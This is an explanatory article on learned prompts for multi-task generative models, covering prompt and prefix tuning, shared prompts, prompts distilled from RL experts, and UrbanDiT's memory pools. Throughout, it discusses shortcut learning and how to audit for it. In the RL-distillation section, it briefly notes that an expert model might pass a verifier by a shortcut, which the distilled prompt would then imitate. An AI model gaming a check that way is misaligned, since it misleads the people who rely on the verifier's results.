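# Adapting one generative model to several tasks with learned prompts, and the risk of shortcuts

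## What a learned prompt is and what counts as a shortcut

A generative model is a neural network that produces new data of the kind it learned from, such as sentences, pictures or readings from traffic sensors. One model can often do several jobs. For example, a traffic model can forecast tomorrow's readings, reconstruct last week's or fill the gaps left by a broken sensor, in more than one city. Developers can steer the model towards a job by adding a learned prompt to its input. This prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) found by training, and the main network that receives it is called the backbone. A learned prompt takes little storage and can steer a very large model. But because it is produced by training and people can't simply read it, it may encode a coincidental pattern in the training data along with the task. A model that relies on such a pattern has taken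 a shortcut, and its outputs stay correct only while the pattern holds.

Suppose a traffic model is trained on data from two cities to forecast a week of readings from the previous two weeks. City A is an office town, busy on weekdays and quiet at weekends. City B is a seaside resort, where the roads fill up on Saturdays. The sensors in A report vehicles per hour, around 1,200 on an ordinary road, while those in B report vehicles per five minutes, around 100, which is the same amount of traffic. In the training data, large numbers therefore always go with an office week and small numbers with a resort week, so the model can forecast well by using the size of the numbers to choose which weekly pattern to repeat. If the model is then used in city C, a resort whose sensors count vehicles per hour, it wrongly forecasts quiet roads for Saturday.

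### Two ways to generate

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, $\Pr(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Training needs only existing text, and it adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain that this narrow objective yields a general tool because a user can phrase almost any task as a text to continue.

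Diffusion models begin with noise. During training, as *Deep generative models as the probability transformation functions* (2025) describes, a fixed procedure adds noise to real data step by step, and the network learns to reverse it. Flow matching is a closely related method with simpler arithmetic, which *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) sets out. Take a real example $x$ and a random noise sample $\epsilon$, and mix them:

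$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the velocity $x - \epsilon$, the direction and speed that lead from noise to data. Suppose a rescaled traffic reading is 1.2 and the noise is −0.4. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is 0 and the velocity is 1.6, and following that velocity for the remaining 0.75 leads to 1.2. Many pairs of noise and data pass through the same mixture, so the best prediction is an average of their velocities, and generation proceeds in steps from pure noise. A traffic model of this type also receives the available readings and a mask that marks which values are given and which it must fill in. The model produces a forecast when the mask covers next week and repairs the data when it covers scattered hours.

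### From written prompts to learned ones

Large language models, and many diffusion models, are transformers. A transformer represents each piece of its input as a vector and passes information between positions by attention. From the vector at each position the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ then collects

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

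where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one, and a position whose key matches the query well contributes more. Anything placed in front of the input can therefore influence what happens at every later position.

With a written prompt, such as "Translate into Chinese" typed before a sentence, the model converts the words of the instruction into vectors and uses them when it processes later positions. The user can also supply example pairs, such as three faulty English sentences with their corrections, followed by a fourth sentence for the model to correct. Neither method changes the model's parameters, and a person can read and edit both the instruction and the examples.

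A learned prompt occupies the same place in the input without consisting of words. Li, Su and Collier (2025), in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, define it as a matrix $P$ of $m$ vectors, each of the same length $d$ as the vectors that represent ordinary tokens. The model receives $[P; E(x)]$, where $E(x)$ is the usual vector form of the input $x$. If the backbone stays fixed, training looks for

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; \mathcal{L}\big(\text{Model}([P; E(x)]),\, y\big),$$

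averaged over the task's examples, where $y$ is the correct output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The search works by gradient descent: compute how a small change in each number of $P$ would alter the error, shift all the numbers a little in the helpful direction, repeat. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) points out that the resulting vectors can lie in regions of the embedding space that no text reaches.

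The approach dates from 2021, when, according to *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Li and Liang matched full retraining on text generation while optimising only 0.1% of the parameters, and Lester and colleagues showed that learned vectors at the input alone catch up with full retraining as models grow.

The drawback is that learned prompts are harder to interpret than written ones. A reader can spot a mention of "city A" in a written prompt, but the learned version is a block of numbers that might represent an office week, large readings, or a blend of the two. Xiao and Zhu likewise note that users cannot directly interpret such prompts and so have trouble understanding how they influence the output.

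### Separate models, frozen backbones and joint training

The simplest way to handle several tasks is to train a separate model for each. This requires a full set of parameters for every task, and nothing learned on one task carries over to the others. But it does prevent one kind of error. The shortcut in the example, using the size of the numbers to identify the city, is possible because one model serves both cities. A model trained only on city A has no need to distinguish it from city B.

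Alternatively, developers can freeze one backbone already trained on a large body of data and train only a prompt for each task. Xiao and Zhu list a version of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 20 such vectors holds 81,920 numbers, about one for every 85,000 parameters of the model. To switch tasks, developers swap only the prompt. Li and colleagues report that basic prompt tuning converges with difficulty, depends on the starting values and the learning rate, and needs enough data.

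The third arrangement trains the backbone and its prompts together, so every training step changes both. *Diffusion Transformers as Open-World Spatiotemporal Foundation Models* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents UrbanDiT, a diffusion model for city data built from scratch in this way. This suits fields such as traffic, where no ready-made backbone may fit the data.

The choice between freezing the backbone and training it jointly with the prompt matters a good deal for an audit, which checks what a prompt encodes and whether the outputs depend on it for the right reason. If the backbone is frozen, removing the prompt restores the original model exactly, so anything learned from the new data must be in the prompt. The backbone can still contribute to a shortcut, because its earlier training may already have tied large counts to office weeks, and the new prompt may merely activate that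 association.

When the prompt and the backbone are trained jointly, there is no fixed backbone to serve as a reference point. The backbone of the traffic model may itself connect large numbers with an office week, in which case a harmless prompt doesn't remove the shortcut. Or the prompt may carry the city's identity, which the backbone then uses like any other information. The shortcut may also be split between them, with the prompt encoding "large numbers" and the backbone turning that into city A's week, so an auditor who inspects either part alone may find nothing wrong. Deleting the prompt is less informative than it would be with a frozen backbone, because the jointly trained backbone never learned to work without one, and bad forecasts afterwards may only reflect the unfamiliar input.

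### Shortcuts in the data and in the task

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the account of shortcuts that much later work builds on. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), makes the definition more exact. It calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut exists once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The link between large numbers and office weeks is thus a fact about the training data, and nobody can tell from the data alone whether the model uses it.

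Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. If the model will only serve cities A and B, and their sensors never change, recognising a city by the size of its numbers does no harm. It becomes a fault when somebody expects the model to forecast traffic in general.

Data shortcuts and task shortcuts need different fixes. A data shortcut relies on a feature of the inputs that happens to go with the target in the training data. If the model instead relies on how the task or dataset was presented, such as its scale, format or mask, that is a task shortcut. The case of A and B is a task shortcut because the roads are equally busy and only the counting unit differs. Converting all readings to one unit removes it without losing useful information. If both cities counted per hour and A had more traffic, the same behaviour would be a data shortcut. This would be harder to fix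 because the model may also have a legitimate need for the traffic volume. Similarly, if every forecasting exercise came from A and every gap-filling exercise from B, the model could identify the city from the mask alone.

Researchers also use the word "confounder" for an attribute that is linked to both input and target, and whose link with the target can change between training and use. Experiments can measure the strength of that link. The counting unit is a confounder in this sense. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for its causal sense, a common cause of both input and target, which in this example would be the city.

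Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case in which a classifier, a model that assigns labels rather than generating content, detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on the hospital's pneumonia rate.

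Training settles on such cues because the error measure scores only the output, not how the model reached it. According to the survey, models tend to prefer a spurious feature when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones. In the traffic case, a single reading shows the size of the numbers, while the weekly pattern appears only over many noisy days. Ten more years of data from A and B would not help, because it would contain the same link.

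Generative models can also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues contrast generative modelling with the training of classifiers, which can pick any feature that separates the classes and ignore everything else about an object. The traffic model has to produce an entire week, but it does so from a given input, and the size of the numbers is enough to choose which week to produce. Geirhos and colleagues also report that pretraining on raw text, as in the early language models BERT and GPT-2, had not solved the problem.

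### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally test a model on a random part of their data that they held back from training. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far they generalize beyond the training data, and their scheme applies to the traffic model as follows.

| What the model does | Training weeks, A and B | Held-back weeks, A and B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks skill: forecasts the same number for every hour | fails | fails | fails |
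| Overfits: has memorised particular weeks, road closures included | passes | fails | fails |
| Takes the shortcut: picks a week by the size of the numbers | passes | passes | fails |
| Works as intended: reads the rhythm from the two weeks it receives | passes | passes | passes |

Testing on the held-back weeks reveals overfitting, but it cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule. Let $P$ be the distribution that both the training and the test data come from. If the two rules give the same output on every input that $P$ can produce, they have the same expected error under $P$ and the same score on any test set drawn from $P$, however large. The rules differ only on inputs that $P$ never produces, such as large numbers with a resort week. If the link is strong but not perfect, and 2% of weeks break it, then about 2% of the test weeks break it too, and those few bad forecasts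 have little effect on the average error.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed.

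A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later given. It exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the particular link the model relies on. The traffic model would pass a test on a new office town that counts per hour, because that link would still hold even though the city is new.

Failure on city C doesn't prove a shortcut either, because C's traffic may depend on something that can't be inferred from two weeks of readings, such as a ferry timetable. How the model fails is better evidence. A model with a shortcut fails, in the phrase of Geirhos and colleagues, "to generalise in the intended direction", and produces a confident, well-formed week that belongs to somewhere else. The auditor can also divide C's readings by twelve, which turns hourly counts into five-minute counts without changing the traffic. If the forecast for Saturday switches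 from quiet roads to full ones, the model was using the size of the numbers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* credits Sturm's work on music recognition with the same idea of changing something that should make no difference and checking whether it does, under the name "method of irrelevant transformations".

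## One learned prompt for each task

The simplest way to use learned prompts is to train one for each task and leave the backbone unchanged. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed this method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* and called it prompt tuning. They tested it on T5, a family of Google language models that take in text and produce text. Even in a classification task, T5 writes out the name of a class. One of their tasks was answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

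### Training, storing and swapping a prompt

Training a prompt for that task takes five steps:

1. Choose a length $m$ and fill an $m \times d$ matrix $P$ with starting values. These can be random numbers, the vectors of common words, or the vectors of the possible answers.
2. Convert a passage and its question into $n$ vectors of length $d$, and put the $m$ prompt vectors in front of them. The backbone receives all $m + n$ vectors.
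3. Compute the loss from the probability that the backbone assigns to the correct answer.
4. Work out how each number in $P$ affected the loss, and adjust only those numbers.
5. Repeat with more examples, then save $P$.

For a model that generates text, the error that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid [P; E(x)],\, y_{<t}\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct output and $\theta$, the backbone's parameters, stays fixed. If the correct answer is a single token and the backbone gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 such updates per task, with 32 examples in each. The procedure has hardly changed since: Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, use the same objective to train prompts of 100 vectors for the language model GPT-2.

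Learned prompts mostly save storage. Each update still involves the full network, because step 4 traces the loss back through the entire backbone to reach $P$. In *Multitask Prompt Tuning Enables Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023) used 100 prompt vectors of 768 numbers each with T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters. Each prompt holds 100 × 768 = 76,800 numbers, about one for every 2,900 parameters of the backbone. For twenty tasks, one backbone with twenty prompts takes up 221.5 million numbers, compared with 4.4 billion for twenty separately retrained models.

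Requests for different tasks can even go through the backbone in the same batch, each with its own prompt in front.

What ends up in a prompt depends on what the developer counts as a task. Suppose the traffic model now has a frozen backbone. If cities A and B each have their own prompt, the size of the numbers is no more useful as a cue than it would be with separate models. If both cities share one "forecasting" prompt, the shortcut is available again. But the same $P$ precedes every input, so it can't contain the identity of the current city, and an auditor wouldn't find "city A" stored there. The prompt can only make the backbone treat large and small numbers differently.

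The backbone also limits what a prompt can achieve. With the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, prompt tuning matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, but it fell behind with smaller versions. Wang and colleagues list T5-Base's average score on five of those tasks as 57.8 with prompt tuning and 73.9 with full retraining. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, prompt tuning reached 54.7%, little better than guessing.

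T5's original training created another obstacle, because the model had learned to fill gaps in a text and to begin every output with a special marker. Retraining the whole model easily removes this behavior. With the backbone frozen, Lester and colleagues found that only two of the five model sizes worked well, and on many tasks the middle sizes never produced a valid class name. They solved this by training the backbone further on ordinary text before freezing it, a step needed only once.

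### Prefix tuning: vectors at every layer

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had just proposed a closely related method. In prompt tuning, the learned vectors enter only at the bottom of the network, and the backbone computes what becomes of them at each later layer. Prefix tuning learns separate vectors for every layer. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need is One*, write this type of method as

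$$H_1 = L_1(P_1, E(x)), \qquad H_i = L_i(P_i, H_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, N,$$

where $L_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ layers, $H_i$ is its output for the text, and $P_i$ holds the learned vectors for that layer. The model discards whatever a layer computes at the prompt positions and inserts fresh learned vectors at the next.

In a transformer, later positions use only the key and value of each prefix position in each layer, so only these need to be stored. A prefix therefore takes $2mdN$ numbers instead of $md$. For 100 positions in a 12-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers, that is 1,843,200 instead of 76,800. Li and Liang used much shorter prefixes, which took about 250,000 to 500,000 numbers for a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters.

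They also found that training these numbers directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller matrix $P'$ along with a feedforward network that expands each row of $P'$ into a full row of the prefix. After training, they computed the prefix, saved it and discarded the network.

The main task was to turn a table into a sentence, for instance a restaurant's name, cuisine and price range into a short description. On the restaurant data, prefix tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with human-written texts, and full retraining scored 68.2. Prefix tuning did less well than full retraining at summarising news articles, where full retraining scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure. A prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model scored 35.05, and one with 2% scored 36.05. So the usual claim that prefix tuning matches full retraining with 0.1% of the parameters holds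 for the tables but not for the summaries.

Li and Liang also tried learned vectors at the input alone, which is essentially prompt tuning. On the restaurant data, BLEU dropped from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors, and twenty did no better. They concluded that input vectors are not expressive enough. A few months later, Lester and colleagues judged the method more favourably, but they used different models and tasks, and their largest model had more than thirty times as many parameters. Their result suggests that adding vectors at the other layers matters less in a large model, but it does not overturn the earlier finding for a small one.

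The two methods also differ in whether the input text affects the learned prompt's representation. In T5's encoder, the part that processes the text, every position attends to every other, so the text that follows an input-level prompt affects how the prompt's representation changes from layer to layer. A prefix's keys and values at each layer are the same for every text.

Liu and colleagues studied this interaction in T5-Base, with ten learned vectors at each layer. The learned vectors attended mostly to one another and little to the words that mark the structure of the input. They also object that developers must find a good prompt length by trial and error for every task. They instead use one learned vector per layer and add the average of the input's vectors to it, so the result varies with the input. They report an average accuracy of 84.03% with the 770-million-parameter T5-Large, 7.5%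 above ordinary prompt tuning. This method moves away from one fixed prompt per task and towards the prompts described in the next section, which are assembled for each input.

### Sharing what several tasks have in common

A prompt trained from scratch can't benefit from what other prompts have learned. This is a particular handicap when the backbone is small or the task has few examples. Earlier remedies used prompts from related tasks as the starting point for a new one. Wang and colleagues instead build the sharing into the prompt itself. In their method, multitask prompt tuning, the prompt for task $k$ is

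$$\hat P_k = P_{\text{shared}} \circ (u_k \otimes v_k^\top),$$

where $P_{\text{shared}}$ has the size of an ordinary prompt, $u_k$ has one number for each of its $m$ vectors, and $v_k$ has one for each of the $d$ dimensions. The circle stands for multiplication entry by entry: the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of the shared prompt is multiplied by $u_{k,i}$ and by $v_{k,j}$. A task can thus turn a whole vector or a whole dimension up or down, but it can't change single entries independently.

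With 100 vectors of 768 numbers, each task adds only 868 numbers to the shared matrix. Eight tasks need 83,744 numbers in total, compared with 614,400 for eight ordinary prompts.

Training directly on all tasks at once made the shared part overfit to the larger datasets. So Wang and colleagues first train an ordinary prompt for each source task. They then train the factored prompts to match the output probabilities and internal activations that the backbone produces with those ordinary prompts. This is called distillation, and the model being imitated is the teacher. For a new task, they start from the shared prompt and train both it and the two task vectors.

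They trained on six large source datasets and tested on 23 target datasets. They report a 16.3% improvement over ordinary prompt tuning on SuperGLUE with T5-Base, and their method beat full retraining on some benchmarks.

A more recent variant, *CrossPT* (2025), gives each task a private prompt and access to several shared ones. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each prompt for the task. *CrossPT* reports better accuracy on the GLUE collection of language tasks, especially with few training examples, and introduces measures of how similar a task's prompt is to the shared ones.

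If all the source datasets have the same formatting quirk, the shared prompt can learn it as a shortcut and pass it on to a new task whose own data never contained it. Higher average benchmark scores don't rule this out, because the quirk may help on the target benchmarks too. The similarity measures in *CrossPT* could show an auditor which tasks draw on a suspect shared prompt, but not what the prompt encodes.

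### Combining prompts distilled from reinforcement learning

Much of the training that makes language models good at mathematics or programming now uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program called a verifier checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers often train a separate expert model for each field this way, then have to combine the experts into one model. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns each expert into a learned prompt for the model it was trained from.

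The training signal is the expert's own writing. They let the expert answer questions from its field, keep the answers that pass the verifier, and train a prompt of 256 vectors so that the frozen original model becomes more likely to produce those answers:

$$P_j^* = \arg\min_{P_j} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_{\theta_0}\big(y_t \mid P_j, x, y_{<t}\big)\Big].$$

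Here $\theta_0$ stands for the model before reinforcement learning. Dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ keeps long answers from dominating. The prompt goes in the system message, the text that comes before the user's question in a chat model's input.

The verifier removes wrong answers, but if the expert uses a shortcut to pass the check, its answers stay in the training set and the prompt learns to imitate them.

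To measure success, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much of the expert's gain the prompt recovers:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{prompted}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%.$$

For example, one model solved 24.90% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning and 44.05% afterwards. With a prompt, the original model solved 45.65%, so the prompt recovered 108% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

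The tests covered 23 pairs of original and expert models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Ten pairs were for mathematics, seven for programming and six for agent tasks, where a model works through many steps such as editing files or issuing commands. Recovery was at least 90% in 22 pairs, and in 15 the prompted model equalled or beat its expert. The lowest figure, 88%, came from a programming expert whose training data are not public, so the prompt had to be trained on other questions.

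These figures are probably somewhat too high, since Zhang and colleagues picked the point in each training run that scored best on the evaluation benchmarks themselves. The recovery percentage is also unreliable when the expert gained little. The highest value, 200%, comes from an expert that improved from 43.45% to 46.07% on a set of 89 tasks, a gain of about two tasks. In another case, the prompted model received the expert's guess about where the bug was, but the original model did not.

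Longer prompts worked better up to a point. On mathematics with one 20-billion-parameter model, 2 vectors recovered 51% of the gain, 8 recovered 74%, 32 recovered 90% and 256 recovered 93%, but 512 recovered only 88%. The verifier helped but was not essential. Training on a set in which only 69% of the answers were correct recovered 90.5% of the gain, compared with 96.1% for correct answers alone. Part of that difference may be due to which questions each set covered.

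#### What happens when the prompts are combined

To test combining prompts, Zhang and colleagues used a model built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base and four existing experts, in mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. They trained the four prompts independently, then placed them one after another in the system message, for a total of 1,024 vectors. They compared this with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which retrains the whole model on its own answers with all the experts as teachers.

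| Scores in % | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFBench) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.94 | 58.61 | 44.38 | 42.71 | 50.41 |
| Matching expert for each field | 81.77 | 66.92 | 50.44 | 67.33 | 66.61 |
| Matching prompt for each field | 80.89 | 64.67 | 49.24 | 66.71 | 65.38 |
| All four prompts together | 80.47 | 64.67 | 57.77 | 68.42 | 67.83 |
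| Retraining with all four teachers | 83.28 | 66.24 | 55.21 | 66.42 | 67.79 |

The four prompts together match the retrained model on average, as the 0.04-point difference is not meaningful. They also beat the matching experts, mostly because the science score is more than eight points higher than with the science prompt alone. Reversing the order of the prompts gave an average of 67.72. For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the final state of each training run, which removes the selection problem described above, but they had chosen the training settings by their effect on IFBench.

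Adding the prompts one at a time raised the average score at every step, from 50.41 to 60.99, 61.67, 63.67 and 67.83, but individual fields did not always improve. The programming prompt lowered the score for following instructions from 66.71 to 64.58, and the mathematics prompt then raised it to 68.42.

Removing prompts from the full set revealed more of these cross-effects. Removing the instruction prompt lowered the IFBench score by 12.88 points, as expected. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered the science score by 6.54 points and raised the programming score by 1.87. The mathematics prompt is named for the data it came from, but it clearly affects more than mathematics. In a separate analysis of a mathematics prompt for another model, Zhang and colleagues link most of its effect to more frequent checking of intermediate results. The section on translating prompts into words examines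 this finding.

A prompt trained alone is always at the start of the system message, but in the combined set other prompts may come before it. A prompt that depends on being first has learned a task shortcut, because its position is part of the set-up and has nothing to do with mathematics or science. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues put a random piece of text, 128 to 256 tokens long, before the prompt in half of the training examples. With all other settings equal, this raised the combined average from 64.50 to 66.60. The prompts trained without this added text had probably come to rely somewhat on their usual surroundings, and testing each prompt on its own would not have revealed this.

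By contrast, training each new prompt with the earlier ones present gave worse results. The averages after the second, third and fourth prompts were 56.44, 58.28 and 65.17, compared with 61.67, 63.67 and 67.83 for independent training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the combined prompts on six benchmarks outside the four fields, including tests of financial reasoning, software tool calls and refusals of unsafe requests. The mean score was 50.3 for the original model, 53.5 for the model retrained with all four teachers and 56.6 for the model with combined prompts. On truthfulness, the retrained model lost 3.6 points and the model with combined prompts lost 0.4. These results suggest that the prompts did little general damage. The benchmarks don't test for shortcuts, because none reverses a cue that held during training.

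The prompts barely slow the model down. With 32 simultaneous requests, each using a different prompt, a server produced 715 tokens per second, compared with 721 for the backbone without prompts. Under the same conditions, LoRA, a popular alternative that adds small trained matrices inside the network, produced 299 tokens per second.

The combination experiment covers only one backbone and four fields, and each additional prompt takes up another 256 positions of the input. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new backbone requires new prompts. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested this dependence with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Its learned prompts kept some of their effect in another version of the model. They beat a written description of the same prompt on 18 of 20 image datasets, and their average lead across all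 20 was 2.3 points on a standard object-detection score. But most of their value was tied to the model they came from.

### Showing the task with an example pair

A learned prompt has to be trained before anyone can use it. *In-Context Learning Unlocked for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prompt Diffusion, an image generator built on the public model Stable Diffusion. Prompt Diffusion needs no separate vectors for each task. Instead, the user supplies a new image to process, a short text and a pair of example images that show the task. If the pair is a depth map (a record of the distance of every point in a scene) and the matching photograph, the model should turn a new depth map into a photograph that fits the text.

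The model joins the two example images, converts the joined pair and the new image into representations of equal size, and adds these representations together. The sum goes into a side branch that guides the image generation. Wang and colleagues trained this system on six tasks at once: producing depth, outline and region maps from photographs, and producing photographs from each kind of map. For every training example, they chose a task at random and made the example pair from another random image.

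ControlNet, an established method for guiding Stable Diffusion, served as the comparison, with a separate version trained for each task. Prompt Diffusion did better on four of the six tasks and slightly worse on the other two. For photographs generated from depth maps, for instance, it scored 18.60 against ControlNet's 19.81 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better.

The advantage over a learned prompt is that anyone can look at the example pair and see which task it shows. But the training set-up gives reason to doubt that the model actually uses the pair. When the task was to produce a map, the accompanying text was a fixed label such as "hed maps" (the outline maps), which already identified the task. When the task was to produce a photograph, the type of map in the input identified it. The model needed the pair only when the task started from a photograph and the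 training procedure had deleted the text, which it did at random for 10% of examples. Half of the tasks start from a photograph, so this was about 5% of the training data. In the remaining 95%, a model that ignored the pair could have done just as well, so the model could have learned a task shortcut.

Some results count against this worry. Wang and colleagues showed the model a pair of images, the same picture in two artistic styles, then gave it a new picture with the uninformative text "A high quality image". The model produced the new picture in the second style, and it could only have learned which style to use from the pair. However, they show only selected outputs and report no scores for them. They also report that the model struggled with some new tasks when the text was ambiguous, as one would expect if it relies heavily on the text. One could test this directly by giving the model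 a photograph, the label "hed maps" and an example pair for depth maps, then checking which kind of map it produces.

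## Memory pools that assemble a prompt for each input

A prompt trained for one task is the same for every input, so it can't adjust when the readings come from a resort rather than an office town. Training a separate prompt for each kind of week would help, but nobody can list all the kinds in advance. With a memory pool, the model doesn't need that list. It stores a few hundred learned vectors, compares each new input with them and blends the closest matches into a prompt for that input alone.

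UrbanDiT (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2024), the diffusion model for city data mentioned earlier, has three such pools. It is a single model trained on taxi trips, crowd movements, population counts and traffic speeds from several cities. The pools supply data prompts that depend on the patterns in the input, and a separate network computes a task prompt from the mask. Both kinds of prompt go in front of the data.

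### Turning city data into one sequence

A transformer needs a sequence of vectors, but city data come in two other forms. Grid data divide the map into equal cells, with one reading per cell at each time step. The Beijing taxi data use a 32 × 32 grid. Graph data attach readings to points in a road network and record which points are neighbours.

UrbanDiT cuts grid data into small blocks called patches. Each patch covers two time steps and a square of 2 × 2 cells. A convolution, which applies the same learned weighted sums to every patch, turns these eight readings into one vector. For $T$ time steps on a grid of $H \times W$ cells, the sequence has

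$$L = \frac{T}{p_t} \times \frac{H}{p_s} \times \frac{W}{p_s}$$

vectors, where $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the patch sizes in time and space, both 2 here. With 24 time steps, the Beijing grid becomes 12 × 16 × 16 = 3,072 vectors.

In graph data, a junction can have any number of neighbours, so there are no such squares. UrbanDiT instead applies a convolution over time at each point, then a graph convolution that combines each point's vector with those of its neighbours. The result is again a list of vectors, so the same transformer can process it.

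UrbanDiT computes attention along time for each place and, separately, across places for each time patch. This takes 256 × 12² + 12 × 256², or about 0.8 million, comparisons per layer, whereas letting all 3,072 vectors attend to one another would take about 9.4 million.

### Five tasks as five masks

UrbanDiT treats every task as filling in missing values. The mask $M$ contains a 1 for each value the model receives and a 0 for each value it must produce. The network's input during generation is

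$$\tilde X^t = X^t \odot (1-M) + X^0 \odot M,$$

where $X^0$ is the real data, $X^t$ the noisy version, and $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The given positions thus hold real values and the others hold noise. If a sensor's readings over four hours are 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and the mask is 1 1 0 0, the network receives 1.2, 0.8 and two noisy numbers, and has to forecast the last two hours.

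| Task | What the mask hides | Example over four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | later time steps | 1 1 0 0 |
| Backward prediction | earlier time steps | 0 0 1 1 |
| Temporal interpolation | time steps in between | 1 0 1 0 |
| Spatial extrapolation | some locations for the whole period | 0 0 0 0 at a hidden location, 1 1 1 1 elsewhere |
| Spatio-temporal imputation | scattered times and places | 1 0 0 1 at one location, 0 1 1 1 at the next |

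In their tests, Yuan and colleagues hid every second time step for interpolation, half of the locations for extrapolation, and a random half of all positions for imputation.

The task prompt comes from the same mask:

$$P_m = \text{Attention}(\text{Flatten}(M)), \qquad X \leftarrow \text{Concat}(P_m, X).$$

UrbanDiT flattens the mask into one long row of zeros and ones, which an attention network condenses into a prompt. Because it computes prompts this way instead of storing five task prompts, it can produce one for a mask that wasn't in its training data, whereas prompt tuning needs a training run for every new task. However, the prompt for an unfamiliar mask isn't guaranteed to be useful.

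The backbone can partly work out the task without the task prompt, since noise at the hidden positions looks different from real data. But that difference shrinks as generation proceeds, and towards the end the values at those positions look like ordinary readings. The task prompt may then be the only clear record of which values the user supplied.

Training alternates between datasets and tasks. At each step, the program picks one of each at random and updates all the parameters $\theta$:

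$$d \sim \text{Uniform}(D), \quad \tau \sim \text{Uniform}(\mathcal{T}), \quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(d, \tau; \theta),$$

where $D$ is the set of datasets, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tasks and $\eta$ the learning rate. With eight datasets and five tasks, for example, each of the 40 combinations would come up about once in 40 steps. The loss is that of rectified flow, a form of the flow matching described earlier, and Yuan and colleagues generate each result in 20 steps.

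The random pairing removes one shortcut from the traffic example, in which the type of mask revealed the city. When every city appears equally often with every task, the type of task does not indicate the city.

### How a pool produces a prompt

UrbanDiT has one pool for patterns over time, one for frequencies and one for patterns across space. Each pool holds 512 entries, each with a key for matching and a value for building the prompt. The keys and values start as random vectors of the same length as the vectors inside the backbone, which is 256 numbers in the small version and 384 in the two larger ones. If every entry has a full-length key and value, the three pools of a larger version contain 3 × 512 × 2 × 384, or about 1.18 million, numbers.

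To search a pool, the model first condenses the input into queries. Attention along the time steps produces one query per location for the time pool, and attention across the locations produces one query per time patch for the spatial pool. The frequency query relies on a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves. Regular rush hours, for instance, show up as a strong wave with a period of one day. The transform gives two numbers for each wave that together record its strength and timing, and UrbanDiT places them side by side. Yuan and colleagues describe four variants, which keep all waves, those stronger than average, the strongest fifth, or a fixed number such as the top three.

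The model then compares a query $q$ with every key $k_i$ and mixes the values $v_i$ accordingly:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{512} \exp(q \cdot k_j)}, \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{512} \alpha_i v_i.$$

This is attention, except that the keys and values are stored parameters instead of being computed from the input. Yuan and colleagues write the first step simply as a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The dot product shown here is the usual way to compute the scores.

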